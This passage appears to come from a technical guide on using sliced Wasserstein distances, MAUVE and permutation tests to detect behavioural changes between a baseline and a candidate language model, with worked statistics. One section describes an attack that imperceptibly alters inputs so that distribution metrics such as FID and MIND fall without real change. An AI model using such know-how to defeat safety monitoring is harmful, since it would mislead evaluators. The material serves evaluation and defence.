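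MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an alternative that also compares two distributions of texts. It represents each text by its last hidden state, sorts the texts from both sets into clusters, and compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. The maximum score is 1, for a perfect match. Clustering makes the comparison simple, but MAUVE doesn't measure differences between texts in the same cluster, so it can miss a few dangerous outputs in a large cluster of ordinary ones.

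MAUVE is also sensitive to how texts end, because it uses the last hidden state. *SOL* compared the medium and large versions of a diffusion model called ELF, whose MAUVE scores differed by 0.168. Removing the last eight tokens from every text reduced the gap to 0.024. If the hidden states are averaged instead, MAUVE can barely distinguish heavy damage to the texts from anything worse. When *SOL* inserted meaningless markers, the score had already fallen from 0.97 to 0.06 at one marker for every ten words.

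To test how well the measures agree with people, *SOL* reused judgements from the original MAUVE study, in which people compared texts from eight configurations of GPT-2 (four model sizes, each with two ways of choosing tokens). The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the human ranking for texts of up to 256 tokens, the maximum length the judges saw. These are worst-case correlations, the lowest that result from moving each configuration's score up or down by one standard deviation.

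| Encoder | Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | MAUVE | 0.881 | 0.643 | 0.833 |
| GPT-2 Large | SOL | 0.952 | 0.762 | 0.929 |
| OLMo 2 1B | MAUVE | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.881 |
| OLMo 2 1B | SOL | 0.952 | 0.762 | 0.929 |
| Dream 7B | MAUVE | 0.905 | 0.690 | 0.881 |
| Dream 7B | SOL | 0.976 | 0.857 | 0.976 |

SOL does better in eight of the nine comparisons, but some of the gaps are tiny. A rank correlation over eight items can only change in steps of about 0.024, so the difference between 0.929 and 0.952 is the smallest possible. For texts of up to 1,024 tokens with GPT-2 Large as the encoder, SOL leads by one or two such steps on each criterion. The researchers had to generate new texts because the original collection was incomplete, so the judges never read the texts that the measures scored. None of the three criteria concerns safety, so fluent,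 sensible and interesting instructions for making a weapon would score well on all of them.

### Choosing the encoder

The encoder affects which parts of a text count most. *SOL* shuffled a fifth of the tokens in the first or last 5% of each text. With OLMo 2, a causal model, SOL rose from 0.870 to 2.048 for early changes but only to 0.913 for late ones. In a causal model, an early change alters every later state, and SOL includes them all, while a late change alters only a few. The pattern is reversed when using last states. With Dream, SOL rose from 2.493 to 4.496 for early changes and 4.621 for late ones. Two of the main reasons for recommending Dream are this even response and its agreement with human judges, which was the strongest overall. Dream takes about five times as long to run as GPT-2 Large.

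The choice of encoder can even change which model ranks as better. With GPT-2 Large or OLMo 2 as the encoder, a diffusion model called LDDM-U came closer to real web text than a conventional model did. With Dream, the conventional model came closer, at a distance of 22.2 compared with 24.2 for LDDM-U. An evaluator who finds a difference with one encoder should therefore check it with another, but should never compare the raw distances from the two encoders. The distance between two sets of real texts is a useful reference point for each encoder, and with Dream it was 2.07.

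Both models' outputs must go through the same encoder, because even identical answers would usually be far apart if they were embedded with different encoders. Every step before encoding must also be the same, such as removing special tokens, cutting long texts and adding the prompt. ELF's training texts had been processed differently from the other models', so *SOL* compared ELF's outputs with a separate reference set whose processing matched.

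It is safer to use an encoder that is neither the baseline nor the candidate, because a model may be biased toward its own texts. When GPT-2 Large was the reference model for generative perplexity, it gave its own texts a better score (7.5) than those of the larger and more capable GPT-2 XL (8.5). *SOL* found that its distance ranked the GPT-2 models in the expected order, from XL down to Small, even with GPT-2 Large as the encoder, but that one test doesn't rule out a bias with other models.

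### Comparing activations

Activations come from the models under study, so no common encoder is available. If the two models' layers have different widths, their vectors have different numbers of coordinates and the distance isn't defined. Equal widths don't solve the problem, because the axes of a hidden layer have no fixed meaning. Suppose an engineer rotates all the activations in a layer and adjusts the surrounding weights so that the model's outputs stay exactly the same. If the activations had been clustered around (3, 0) in two dimensions, a quarter turn would move them to around (0, 3), and the difference in means alone would contribute 9 to SW_2². Two separately trained models can also differ in this way without differing in behaviour.

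A fine-tuned or quantized candidate is easier to compare with the baseline because it starts from the baseline's weights and usually keeps roughly the same activation axes. The evaluator still has to choose which texts the models process. If each model processes its own answers, the distance reflects changes in the text as well as changes in how the model represents text. Using the same texts for both models removes the changes in the text.

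Identical texts also allow a simpler comparison, because each text gives a pair of vectors whose difference can be measured directly. The sliced distance does not use this pairing. If the harmful requests produced the activations that an equal number of harmless requests used to produce, and vice versa, the distance would be zero.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers some of the clearest evidence that comparing activations, even only their means, can reveal something about behaviour. It studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking. It ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. It then used the model itself to translate this average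 difference into words. For the financial model, the results included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the texts had nothing to do with finance. Removing the difference from the activations made the fine-tuned models worse on their training material and better on unrelated text, so the difference affected their outputs.

A sliced distance would detect such a trace, since SW_2² includes the squared difference in means divided by d. But the difference in means takes less computation, and its direction can reveal what the training was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also reports that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A developer who fine-tunes on varied data may therefore find no such trace even when behaviour has changed.

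The full multivariate distance has helped locate errors in mathematical reasoning. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem eight times and kept the 84% of problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. For each window of 100 tokens, they computed W_1 between its hidden states and those of the most similar window from an attempt with the opposite result. They used the Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves a smoothed version of the transport problem. To judge whether the reasoning was still sound at that point, they let the model finish the solution 16 times and counted the correct answers.

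As the solutions went on, the distance rose and the success rate fell, with a rank correlation of −0.96. That figure overstates the connection, because any two quantities that change steadily during a solution will be strongly correlated. Comparing neighbouring windows in the same attempt is more informative. Where the success rate changed by at least one completion in 16, the correlation between its change and the change in distance was a moderate −0.42. Even so, when Chen and colleagues used the distances to give more weight to the parts of a solution where correct and incorrect attempts diverged, training produced better results than the standard method on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The approach requires knowing which final answers are correct, and an evaluator looking for unanticipated changes often doesn't know this.

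*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* used sentence embeddings rather than activations. The data were 150 answers to each of 200 factual questions from ten models. For each question, the paper measured the distances between all pairs of correct answers and between all pairs of hallucinated ones, then compared the two lists using a one-dimensional distance. In the example it shows in detail, the result was well above the shuffled-label baseline described earlier for the vast majority of questions, so hallucinated answers are spread out differently from correct ones, usually more widely. This doesn't show that they lie in a different place, because two groups with the same spread would give a distance of zero however far apart they were. The groups overlapped heavily, and the average distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the average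 distance within a group.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) report the main contrary finding in *CrossHallu*. They trained detectors of hallucinations in English and Arabic on internal signals from six models. One signal was a Wasserstein distance between a token's hidden states at successive layers. They first turned each state into a probability distribution over its entries, so the distance compares two lists of numbers in one dimension. Each model had its own pattern of distances across layers, which was largely the same for true and hallucinated answers, so they concluded that the distance mainly reflected the model's architecture. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two states, separated the answers more clearly, especially in the upper layers.

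This is a reason not to read meaning into any Wasserstein distance computed from activations, but it has limited relevance to comparisons between a baseline and a candidate. Alansari and colleagues compared layers within one model, one token at a time, and drew this conclusion from plots of representative examples. Comparing the same layer in two versions of a model holds the architecture fixed.

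Work on quantization comes closer to that comparison. In *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss*, Cao, Yin and Aref adjusted compressed models to reduce the sliced distance between their layers' outputs and those of the original models. Adding this goal to the usual point-by-point matching of outputs recovered 4% to 20% of the accuracy lost by the language model LLaMA-2-7B and 1% to 8% of that lost by OPT-6.7B. Reducing the distance went along with a partial return of the original behaviour, but the gains were small and concerned general ability, not safety.

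### Scaling and whitening

The coordinates of activations can have very different scales, and a few large ones can dominate almost every slice. Suppose a vector has 100 independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. In about 92% of random directions, the large coordinate accounts for more than half of the slice's variance.

If an update shifts one of the small coordinates by one standard deviation, SW_2² increases by 1²/100, or 0.01. With 5,000 outputs per model, chance differences in the mean of the large coordinate alone add 0.04 on average, which is enough to hide the real change.

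Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The shift still adds 0.01, but chance differences in the means now add only 0.0004 across all 100 coordinates. Chen and colleagues divided their distances by the average length of the hidden states. This makes values from different problems easier to compare, but it scales every coordinate equally, so the balance between coordinates doesn't change.

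Whitening goes further by also removing correlations between coordinates. It multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, so that the data have the same variance in every direction. A shift of the mean by a vector m then contributes mᵀΣ⁻¹m/d to SW_2² instead of ‖m‖²/d, so changes along directions in which the baseline hardly varies count for much more. This helps if a dangerous change lies in such a direction, but it amplifies trivial changes too. If the baseline's standard deviation in some direction is 0.001, a shift of 0.001 counts as much as a shift of 100 in the large coordinate. Serving the candidate at lower numerical precision could cause the 0.001 shift without noticeably changing its behaviour.

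Whitening can also make two samples from the same model look different. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the evaluator estimates Σ from 5,000 baseline activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. Random matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated variance will be about 0.009. After whitening, the baseline sample has a variance of exactly 1 in that direction, while a new sample from the same model has a variance of about 110. With 384 coordinates, the new sample's variance would be only about 1.9. If there are more coordinates than activation vectors, the estimated Σ has no inverse.

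The evaluator can avoid this false difference by estimating the transformation from separate outputs and applying it unchanged to both models. In a supplementary test, *SOL* did this by choosing the main directions of variation from 10,000 real texts that it left out of the comparison. Adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it also limits the amplification. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* did this when it searched for the single direction that best separated correct from hallucinated answers. Along that direction, the average distance between the groups was 7.26 times the distance within them, up from 1.13. Finding the direction required labelled examples of both kinds of answer, and using directions from a harm classifier also requires labelled examples.

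Standardising each model's vectors separately would be a mistake, because it gives every coordinate the same mean and variance in both sets, which erases any difference in mean or variance between the models. Alansari and colleagues had good reason to normalise English and Arabic separately, since they wanted one detector to work in both languages despite a difference in scale, but an evaluator wants to measure that kind of difference. Raw, standardised and whitened vectors can give different results, so the evaluator should choose between them before looking at the candidate's outputs.

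## Choosing the number of samples and slices

Once the vectors are fixed, the evaluator has to choose n, the number of outputs from each model, and L, the number of directions. If n is too small, the samples misrepresent the models' distributions, and if L is too small, the average over slices misrepresents the average over the whole sphere. *SOL* proves an error bound for its double-sliced distance that is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as n grows and another that shrinks as L grows. A large L therefore cannot make up for a small n. For example, a million directions applied to 100 outputs per model give a very precise distance between the two samples, but that distance may be far from the distance between the models.

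### How fast the sampling error falls

The sampling error of SW_1 is the expected distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. Xu and Huang (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein Distance*, prove that this error falls like n^(−1/2) exactly when

∫ √P(‖X‖ > t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity,

is finite, where X is a random vector from the distribution. This is slightly stricter than requiring a finite variance. If the probability of a vector longer than t falls like t^(−2.1), the condition holds, but if it falls like t^(−2), it fails. Embeddings scaled to length 1 always satisfy it. Quadrupling the number of outputs then halves the error in any dimension, whereas the full Wasserstein distance can require 2^d times as many.

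Nietert and colleagues give rates for other values of p, assuming that the distribution is log-concave. This means that the logarithm of its density curves downwards everywhere, as it does for a normal distribution, so the density cannot have two separate peaks. For p = 2 the rate is n^(−1/2) times √(log n), and for p above 2 it slows to n^(−1/p). They also show that if two different distributions both lie in a bounded region, the error in the estimated distance between them falls like n^(−1/2) for every p.

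The dimension d does not appear in these exponents, but Martinez-Sermeno, Jaramillo and Van Horebeek (2026), in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distances for Bridging Empirical and True Distributions*, note that the constants may still depend on it. In the log-concave bound, the constant is proportional to the largest standard deviation in any direction. For 384 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, this standard deviation is 1. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, it is √192.5, so the bound is almost 14 times higher. The bound is pessimistic in this case, because the variance averaged over all slices is still 1. In the result for bounded regions, the constant depends on the region's diameter, which is √d if each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. For the max-sliced distance, which uses the single direction with the largest difference, Nietert and colleagues' bound has a further factor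 of d.

### The null level

Rates describe how quickly the error falls but not how large it is. For W_1 on a single slice, a short calculation gives its size.

Suppose two samples of n numbers come from the same distribution, with cumulative distribution function F. At any point t, the share of each sample at or below t varies by chance around F(t). The difference between the two shares has a mean of zero and a variance of 2F(t)(1 − F(t))/n. For large n it is approximately normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Since W_1 is the area between the two cumulative functions,

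E W_1 ≈ (2/√(πn)) · ∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt.

For a standard normal distribution, the integral is about 1.61. So although the true distance is zero, the expected distance is about 0.081 with 500 numbers in each sample, 0.026 with 5,000, and 0.008 with 50,000.

Adding slices does not reduce this level. If the embeddings follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, every slice is standard normal too, so the average over slices is also about 0.026 for any L. More slices only make the result vary less between sets of random directions.

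The null level matters more in high dimensions because, as shown earlier, each slice captures less of a real change. For a shift of length 1, the true SW_1 is 0.041 in 384 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it is only 0.012, less than half the null level for 5,000 outputs per model.

For p = 2, the null level and the effect of a shift add. With 5,000 outputs per model and standard normal embeddings, the null level of SW_2² is about 0.00134. Shifting one model's embeddings by a vector m raises the expected value by exactly ‖m‖²/d, which is 0.0026 for a shift of length 1 in 384 dimensions.

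Choosing p = 2 can increase the number of outputs needed when they form separate clusters. *SOL* uses a distribution with half its mass at each of two points to show that the error of W_2 can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4). Suppose a refusal score equals −1 for half of the baseline's answers and +1 for the rest. The share of refusals in two samples of 5,000 of these answers will differ by about 0.8 percentage points on average. Matching the samples means moving that share a distance of 2, so W_1 averages 0.016. W_2 squares the distance before averaging and takes the root afterwards, which gives about 0.18. Halving the W_1 figure takes four times as many outputs, while halving the W_2 figure takes 16 times as many. An evaluator using yes-or-no scores therefore has a good reason to prefer p = 1.

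### The error from using finitely many directions

For two fixed samples, each random direction θ gives a one-dimensional result W_p(P_θ, Q_θ)^p. Because the directions are independent, the standard deviation of the average of L results is 1/√L times that of a single result. Nguyen notes that this is the usual Monte Carlo rate. *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* (Sisouk, Delon and Tierny, 2025) describes it as slow but independent of the dimension.

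We can calculate the error exactly when two distributions differ only by a shift m. The squared distance on each slice is then ‖m‖² times the squared cosine of the angle between m and the slice's direction θ. In high dimension d, the squared cosine has a mean of 1/d and a standard deviation of about √2/d, so the estimate of SW_2² from L slices has a relative error of about √(2/L). This is 45% with 10 slices, 14% with 100 and 4.5% with 1,000, whether d is 384 or 4,096. The relative error of SW_2 itself is roughly half as large when L is large.

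An estimate from few slices is more often too low than too high, because most directions contribute less than the average and a few contribute much more. With 10 slices, it is too low about 56% of the time. Tran and colleagues also remark that the estimate often falls below the true distance in practice.

### Why most directions are nearly orthogonal to a change

The contributions are uneven because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given change. Since the squared cosine averages 1/d, the typical cosine is about 1/√d. In 384 dimensions, 95% of random directions make an angle between about 84° and 96° with the change.

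The dimension-free rate above applies to estimating the average over all directions. Tran and colleagues say that the sliced distance needs exponentially more slices as the dimension grows, which is true of finding a direction close to the change by chance. In 384 dimensions, only about one random direction in 10^25 lies within 60° of the line along which the change occurs. Estimating the average is much easier because nearly perpendicular directions also contribute to it. An evaluator can therefore estimate SW with 1,000 random slices, but the largest distance among those slices may be far below the max-sliced distance.

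Published bounds can also suggest that the slicing error falls as the dimension d grows. *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) summarises three. The earliest, by Nadjahi and colleagues, depends on the dimension only through the variance of the results across slices. Nietert and colleagues bound that variance for log-concave distributions and obtain an error of order 1/√(Ld) for L slices, provided the means and the largest variances stay fixed as d grows. In their simulations, the error fell with dimension for two distributions with the same mean, but not for two whose means moved further apart as the dimension grew.

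This is an advantage only in absolute terms. For a shift of fixed length, SW_2² also falls like 1/d, so its relative error stays at √(2/L).

Xu and Huang turn a similar argument into a minimum number of slices. The estimate of SW_p^p is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

L ≥ 2K² · log(2/δ) / ((d − 1)ε²)

where K = p · W_p(P, Q)^(p−1) · (M_p(P) + M_p(Q)) and M_p is the p-th root of the average of ‖x‖^p. For p = 1, K is just the sum of the average vector lengths. With 384-dimensional embeddings of length 1, an accuracy of 0.005 at 95% probability requires about 3,100 slices by this formula. Individual slices then have a standard deviation of at most about 0.05 on average, so 0.005 is not especially precise. For larger p the formula contains the full Wasserstein distance, which the evaluator was trying to avoid computing.

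Sisouk and colleagues cite a 2023 result that the estimated distance almost surely distinguishes any two different discrete distributions only if the number of slices L is greater than the dimension d. This suggests using at least 385 slices for 384-dimensional embeddings and 4,097 for activations of width 4,096. The result covers every pair of distributions, including pairs that differ in only a few directions, so an evaluator can often detect an ordinary change with fewer slices.

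Random directions cluster in some parts of the sphere and leave gaps in others, so spacing them more evenly can reduce the error. With only two behaviour scores, the directions lie on a circle, and spacing them equally makes the error fall like 1/L. Sisouk and colleagues find that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which generalise this even spacing, work well in low to intermediate dimensions but lose their advantage as the dimension rises. Independent random directions therefore remain the practical choice for embeddings and activations, which are high-dimensional.

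### When the data occupy only part of the space

Real embeddings rarely vary equally in all directions. Tran and colleagues cite estimates that the images in two standard collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet, effectively occupy fewer than 50 dimensions. Their result for data in a k-dimensional subspace, which gave the factor k/d for SW_2², covers every p:

SW_p^p in the full space = (C_k / C_d) · SW_p^p in the subspace

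where C_d = 2^(p/2) · Γ((d + p)/2) / Γ(d/2). For p = 2, C_d equals d. They tested the theorem with 500 points from each of two normal distributions and 1,000 slices, embedding the points in spaces of up to 1,000 dimensions, and the measured ratios followed the formula.

Rescaling by a constant doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise, but the number of dimensions the data occupy does. Suppose d-dimensional embeddings follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of k directions and do not vary in the others, and an update shifts them by a distance of 1 within those k directions. The shift adds 1/d to SW_2², while the null level for 5,000 outputs per model is about 0.00134 · k/d. The ratio of the two doesn't depend on d, and it falls from about 37 when k = 20 to about 2 when k = 384.

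Adding coordinates that are always zero therefore doesn't worsen this ratio, but adding ones that vary without carrying information about the change does. An evaluator could remove such coordinates by keeping only the main directions of variation in a separate set of baseline outputs. But the evaluator could then miss a change in the candidate along one of the discarded directions, where the baseline hardly varied.

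### MIND and the Fréchet distance

The most detailed evidence on how many samples and slices are enough in practice comes from image generation. Developers there usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses Inception-v3, an image classifier, to turn each picture into a vector of 2,048 numbers. FID fits a normal distribution to the vectors of the real images and another to those of the generated images. It then takes the squared W_2 between the two normal distributions, for which there is a formula:

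FID = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2(Σ_Y Σ_X)^(1/2))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This formula avoids estimating the full Wasserstein distance from samples, but each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries. Evaluators typically use 10,000 to 50,000 images to estimate each matrix. FID is also zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance, even if their shapes differ.

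In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed replacing FID with the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), a sliced distance between the same vectors. MIND is 3d · SW_2². The factor d offsets how SW_2² shrinks as the dimension d grows, and they chose the 3 to make MIND's values similar in size to FID's.

They trained a diffusion model on small ImageNet images and measured how often each distance made a mistake. In one test, a mistake meant that two samples of real images came out at least as far apart as a real sample and a generated one. MIND reliably distinguished the two cases with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. During training, MIND with 5,000 images also closely tracked FID with 50,000. Computing MIND was more than 100 times faster, not counting the time saved by generating fewer images.

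The number of slices mattered less. Ten slices gave substantially worse results, but 100 did almost as well as 1,000, and the researchers saw no useful reduction in variance beyond that. This agrees with the relative errors calculated above for a shift, and shows that L can be well below the data's 2,048 dimensions for differences of this kind.

Berthet and colleagues tested how well MIND, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and a sliced version of FID put five stages of the model's training in the right order. They repeated the test 512 times at sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, and the three measures performed similarly. The sliced FID compares only the mean and standard deviation of each slice, so the rest of each slice's shape added little in this test. MIND's advantage over MMD is mainly practical, because MMD needs a table of n² comparisons and a choice of scale for its features, and MIND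 doesn't.

In the test closest to a safety evaluator's problem, Berthet and colleagues replaced 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the ImageNet pictures with photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA collection. A measure succeeded only if it ranked all five mixtures in order. With 5,000 or more images, MIND did as well as MMD, and FID did worse. The same was true when they blurred the images or placed faint squares on them.

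This is good evidence that a sliced distance can detect a small share of unusual outputs. But the smallest share tested was 1%, or 50 faces in 5,000 images, and a rate of one in 10,000 is a hundred times lower. Portraits also differ from general photographs in many obvious ways, while a harmful answer may resemble ordinary answers much more closely.

### An attack that matches the mean and covariance

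Berthet and colleagues also tested whether someone could lower each score without improving the images. For a target distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, let u_i be the unit vectors along the principal axes of Σ and λ_i the variance along each. They placed two points on each axis, at μ + √(tr Σ) · u_i and μ − √(tr Σ) · u_i, and gave each a probability of λ_i/(2 tr Σ). These points have mean μ, and their variance along u_i is twice that probability times tr Σ, which is λ_i. They therefore match the target's mean and covariance, so their FID is zero, although they look nothing like typical samples from the target.

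For the attack, the researchers took 4,096 copies of one picture and adjusted the pixels of each copy until its vector was close to one of these points. The adjustments were too small to see, so the copies still looked identical. The table gives the share of each measure's original value that remained.

| Measure | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| FID using means only | 2.6% |
| Sliced FID | 4.2% |
| FID | 11.2% |
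| MMD | 12.2% |
| MIND | 31.1% |

MIND and the sliced FID both average over projections, so the gap between 31.1% and 4.2% comes from comparing the whole shape of each slice instead of just its mean and standard deviation. But MIND still fell by more than two-thirds while the pictures looked the same. The attack was also designed against FID, and optimising the images to reduce MIND itself might well lower it further. A developer who trains a model to reduce a sliced distance should therefore not use the same distance and encoder as evidence that the model is safe.

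### Settings for text

*SOL* also uses 5,000 samples from each distribution, but more slices than MIND. With GPT-2 Large, whose hidden states have 1,280 dimensions, it uses 1,024 directions and 1,024 random functions for its second stage of slicing. With Dream, whose states have 3,584 dimensions, it uses 8,192 of each. In both cases the average value settled with fewer slices (after a few hundred with Dream), but results from different random draws kept getting closer together as more slices were added.

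*SOL* found that, with GPT-2 Large, the choice of texts caused more variation than the choice of slices until the number of texts reached roughly 5,000. Adding slices also takes relatively little compute. For 5,000 texts from each source on one graphics card, computing the distance took about one second with 1,024 slices at each stage and 19 seconds with 8,192. Computing the hidden states took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 with Dream, and generating the texts took further time. An evaluator can therefore choose a large L and devote most of the compute to outputs.

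Whether 5,000 outputs are enough depends on the size of the difference. *SOL* reports a distance of 2.07 between two sets of real texts, which is the null level, and 22.2 for the conventional language model. Because the null level adds roughly to the squared distance, it accounts for less than 1% of that model's squared distance. A lightly fine-tuned candidate may be much closer to its baseline, so the null level could make up most of the measured distance.

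### Setting n and L for a comparison

The evaluator can measure the null level directly by splitting the baseline's outputs, which avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. One procedure that follows from these results is:

1. Collect 2n outputs from the baseline and n from the candidate, starting with n = 5,000 if the budget allows. Split the baseline's outputs at random into two halves of n.
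2. Draw L = 1,000 directions. Compute the distance between the two baseline halves, which estimates the null level, and the distance between one half and the candidate's outputs. Use the same directions for both, as *SOL* does within each comparison, so that an unusual draw affects them in a similar way.
3. Repeat the second step with several new sets of directions. Double L until the results vary much less than the gap between the two distances.
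4. Increase n and measure both distances again. Continue until the distance to the candidate is stable.

Both comparisons need samples of the same size. Splitting 5,000 baseline outputs into halves of 2,500 would give a null level of 0.036 for standard normal slices with p = 1, instead of the 0.026 for two samples of 5,000.

The table shows the approximate average values of SW_2² that the evaluator should expect from the fourth step if the embeddings are standard normal in 384 dimensions and the candidate's are shifted by a distance of 1. The true value is 0.0026.

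| Outputs per sample | Between baseline halves | Between baseline and candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0039 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 |

With 500 outputs, most of the measured distance is noise. As n grows, the distance between the baseline halves keeps falling towards zero, while the distance to the candidate levels off near the true value. If both keep falling together, the outputs so far provide no evidence of a difference. A permutation test can check whether any remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. If the budget runs out before the measured distance is stable, the evaluator should report the null level beside it, with the n and L used for both.

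## Testing whether a measured difference is real

Two samples from the same model are always some distance apart. Splitting the baseline's outputs in half and measuring the distance between the halves shows roughly how far, but to claim that the candidate differs, an evaluator needs a threshold that the distance would rarely exceed by chance.

No general formula gives that threshold. In *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, Tran and Schreuder (2025) simulated the distance between two samples of 8,000 points from the same distribution. They repeated this 4,000 times each for a normal distribution, a uniform distribution and a mixture of two normal distributions, and the spread of distances varied considerably between the three. An evaluator doesn't know which distribution the embeddings follow, and a guessed threshold can cause too many false alarms, as it did in the retail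 monitoring system.

### The permutation test

A permutation test gets its threshold from the outputs themselves. For the sliced distance, the steps are:

1. Pool the n baseline vectors and the n candidate vectors, and draw L random directions.
2. Compute the sliced distance between the two original groups.
3. Shuffle the labels, so that a random n of the pooled vectors count as the baseline's and the rest as the candidate's. Compute the distance again with the same directions. Repeat this B times.
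4. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(B + 1). Report a difference if it is at most α, the false-alarm rate the evaluator is willing to accept, such as 5%.

The added 1 counts the original labelling, which is one of the B + 1 labellings compared. With 200 shuffles and α = 5%, the original distance must be among the ten largest of the 201 distances to be significant.

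Suppose the baseline model's toxicity scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the candidate's are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The groups don't overlap, but there are only 20 ways to give three of the six scores the baseline's label. Two of them, the original labeling and the one that swaps the two models, produce the largest distance, so the p-value is at least 2/20, or 10%. With four scores from each model, the same complete separation would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 3%.

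The test controls false alarms because, if the two models have the same output distribution, the 2n vectors are independent draws from it and their labels are arbitrary. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable. Without ties, the original distance is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 distances, so its chance of ranking in the top ten of 201 is 10/201, or just under 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. This holds for any sample size, number of dimensions or shape of distribution, even with a single slice. Tran and Schreuder checked it on 2,000 pairs of samples, with only 50 points per sample in 60 dimensions, and found a false-alarm rate between 4.8% and 5.0% with 25, 50 or 100 slices.

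The guarantee fails if an earlier step treats the two groups differently, as whitening does when the covariance matrix comes from the baseline sample alone. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating the matrix from the pooled vectors without their labels, or from separate outputs. Choosing between results also increases false alarms. An evaluator who tried ten unrelated encoders and reported the smallest p-value would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time, and one who kept adding outputs and retesting until the p-value fell below 5% would have a false-alarm rate well above 5%. The evaluator can use trial runs to choose n and L, but should then run the test once on fresh outputs.

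Shuffling takes little computation because the projections stay the same. The computer projects and sorts the pooled vectors once per slice, and each shuffle then needs only one pass through each sorted list. With 5,000 outputs per model, 384 dimensions, 1,000 slices and 1,000 shuffles, the test takes about 1.4 × 10^10 operations, whereas solving the full transport problem 1,000 times would take about 10^14.

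### Several outputs per prompt

Evaluators often sample many answers to each prompt, and these answers resemble each other, so the right way to shuffle in a permutation test depends on how the evaluator collected the outputs.

Suppose both models answer the same 100 prompts 50 times each. If the models behave identically, their answers to any one prompt are exchangeable, so the evaluator should shuffle the model labels within each prompt. Shuffling labels freely across all 10,000 answers would give one group more answers to some prompts than the other group, which never happens in the real data. Suppose also that one coordinate of the embeddings has a variance of 9 between prompts and 1 within them. If the models are the same, the difference between their means on that coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.020, but free shuffling produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.063.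 The threshold is then about three times too high, and the test misses real changes.

The problem is reversed when each model gets different prompts. If each model answers its own 100 prompts 50 times, the difference between the means has a standard deviation of 0.425, because each sample contains only 100 independent prompts. Free shuffling splits up the answers to each prompt and still gives 0.063. A test of the means at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 77% of the time. The sliced distance includes the difference in means, so a test based on it has the same problem. The evaluator should keep all the answers to a prompt together and shuffle the labels of whole prompts.

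Whole-prompt shuffling also works when both models answer the same prompts. For each prompt, the two models' sets of answers are swapped with probability one half. This is the safer choice if the vectors from one prompt are not independent, as when an evaluator splits long answers into passages. The test needs at least six prompts to reach the 5% level. Five prompts allow only 32 labellings, and swapping all five gives the original distance, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 6%.

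Free shuffling is correct if the evaluator draws a new prompt at random for every output, because the prompt-output pairs are then independent.

### How small a difference the test can detect

A test that never reported a difference would have no false alarms. It also needs power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Tran and Schreuder prove that the permutation test reaches any chosen power once

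SW_p(P, Q)^p ≥ C/√(min(L, n))

for distributions confined to a ball of radius D. The constant C depends on D, p, the false-alarm rate, the chosen power and the number of shuffles, but not on the dimension d.

The proof shows that the measured distance is unlikely to fall below the true one by more than a margin that shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√L. It also shows that the threshold is unlikely to be high, because both halves of a random split resemble the pooled sample. The shuffled values of SW_p^p average at most (4D)^p · √(2/n), and they stay close to that average because swapping two outputs between the halves changes the value by at most 2(2D)^p/n. The test detects the difference when the true distance exceeds the margin plus the bound on the threshold.

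The bound contains the smaller of L and n, so the guarantee keeps improving only if the number of slices grows with the number of outputs. That requirement covers the worst case. For a simple shift of the embeddings, using more than 1,000 slices makes little difference.

The theorem describes how the detectable difference shrinks as the numbers of outputs and slices grow, but it doesn't help in choosing a sample size. For embeddings of length 1, p = 1, 5,000 outputs and 5,000 slices, the constants in the proof guarantee 80% power only when SW_1 is at least 0.275. In 384 dimensions, SW_1 between such embeddings cannot exceed 0.081, because no vector has to move further than 2 and a slice captures, on average, about 4.1% of any move. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee 80% power for any difference until the numbers of outputs and slices each reach about 57,000. In practice, the test works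 with far fewer outputs, and an evaluator can estimate its power by simulating a known change.

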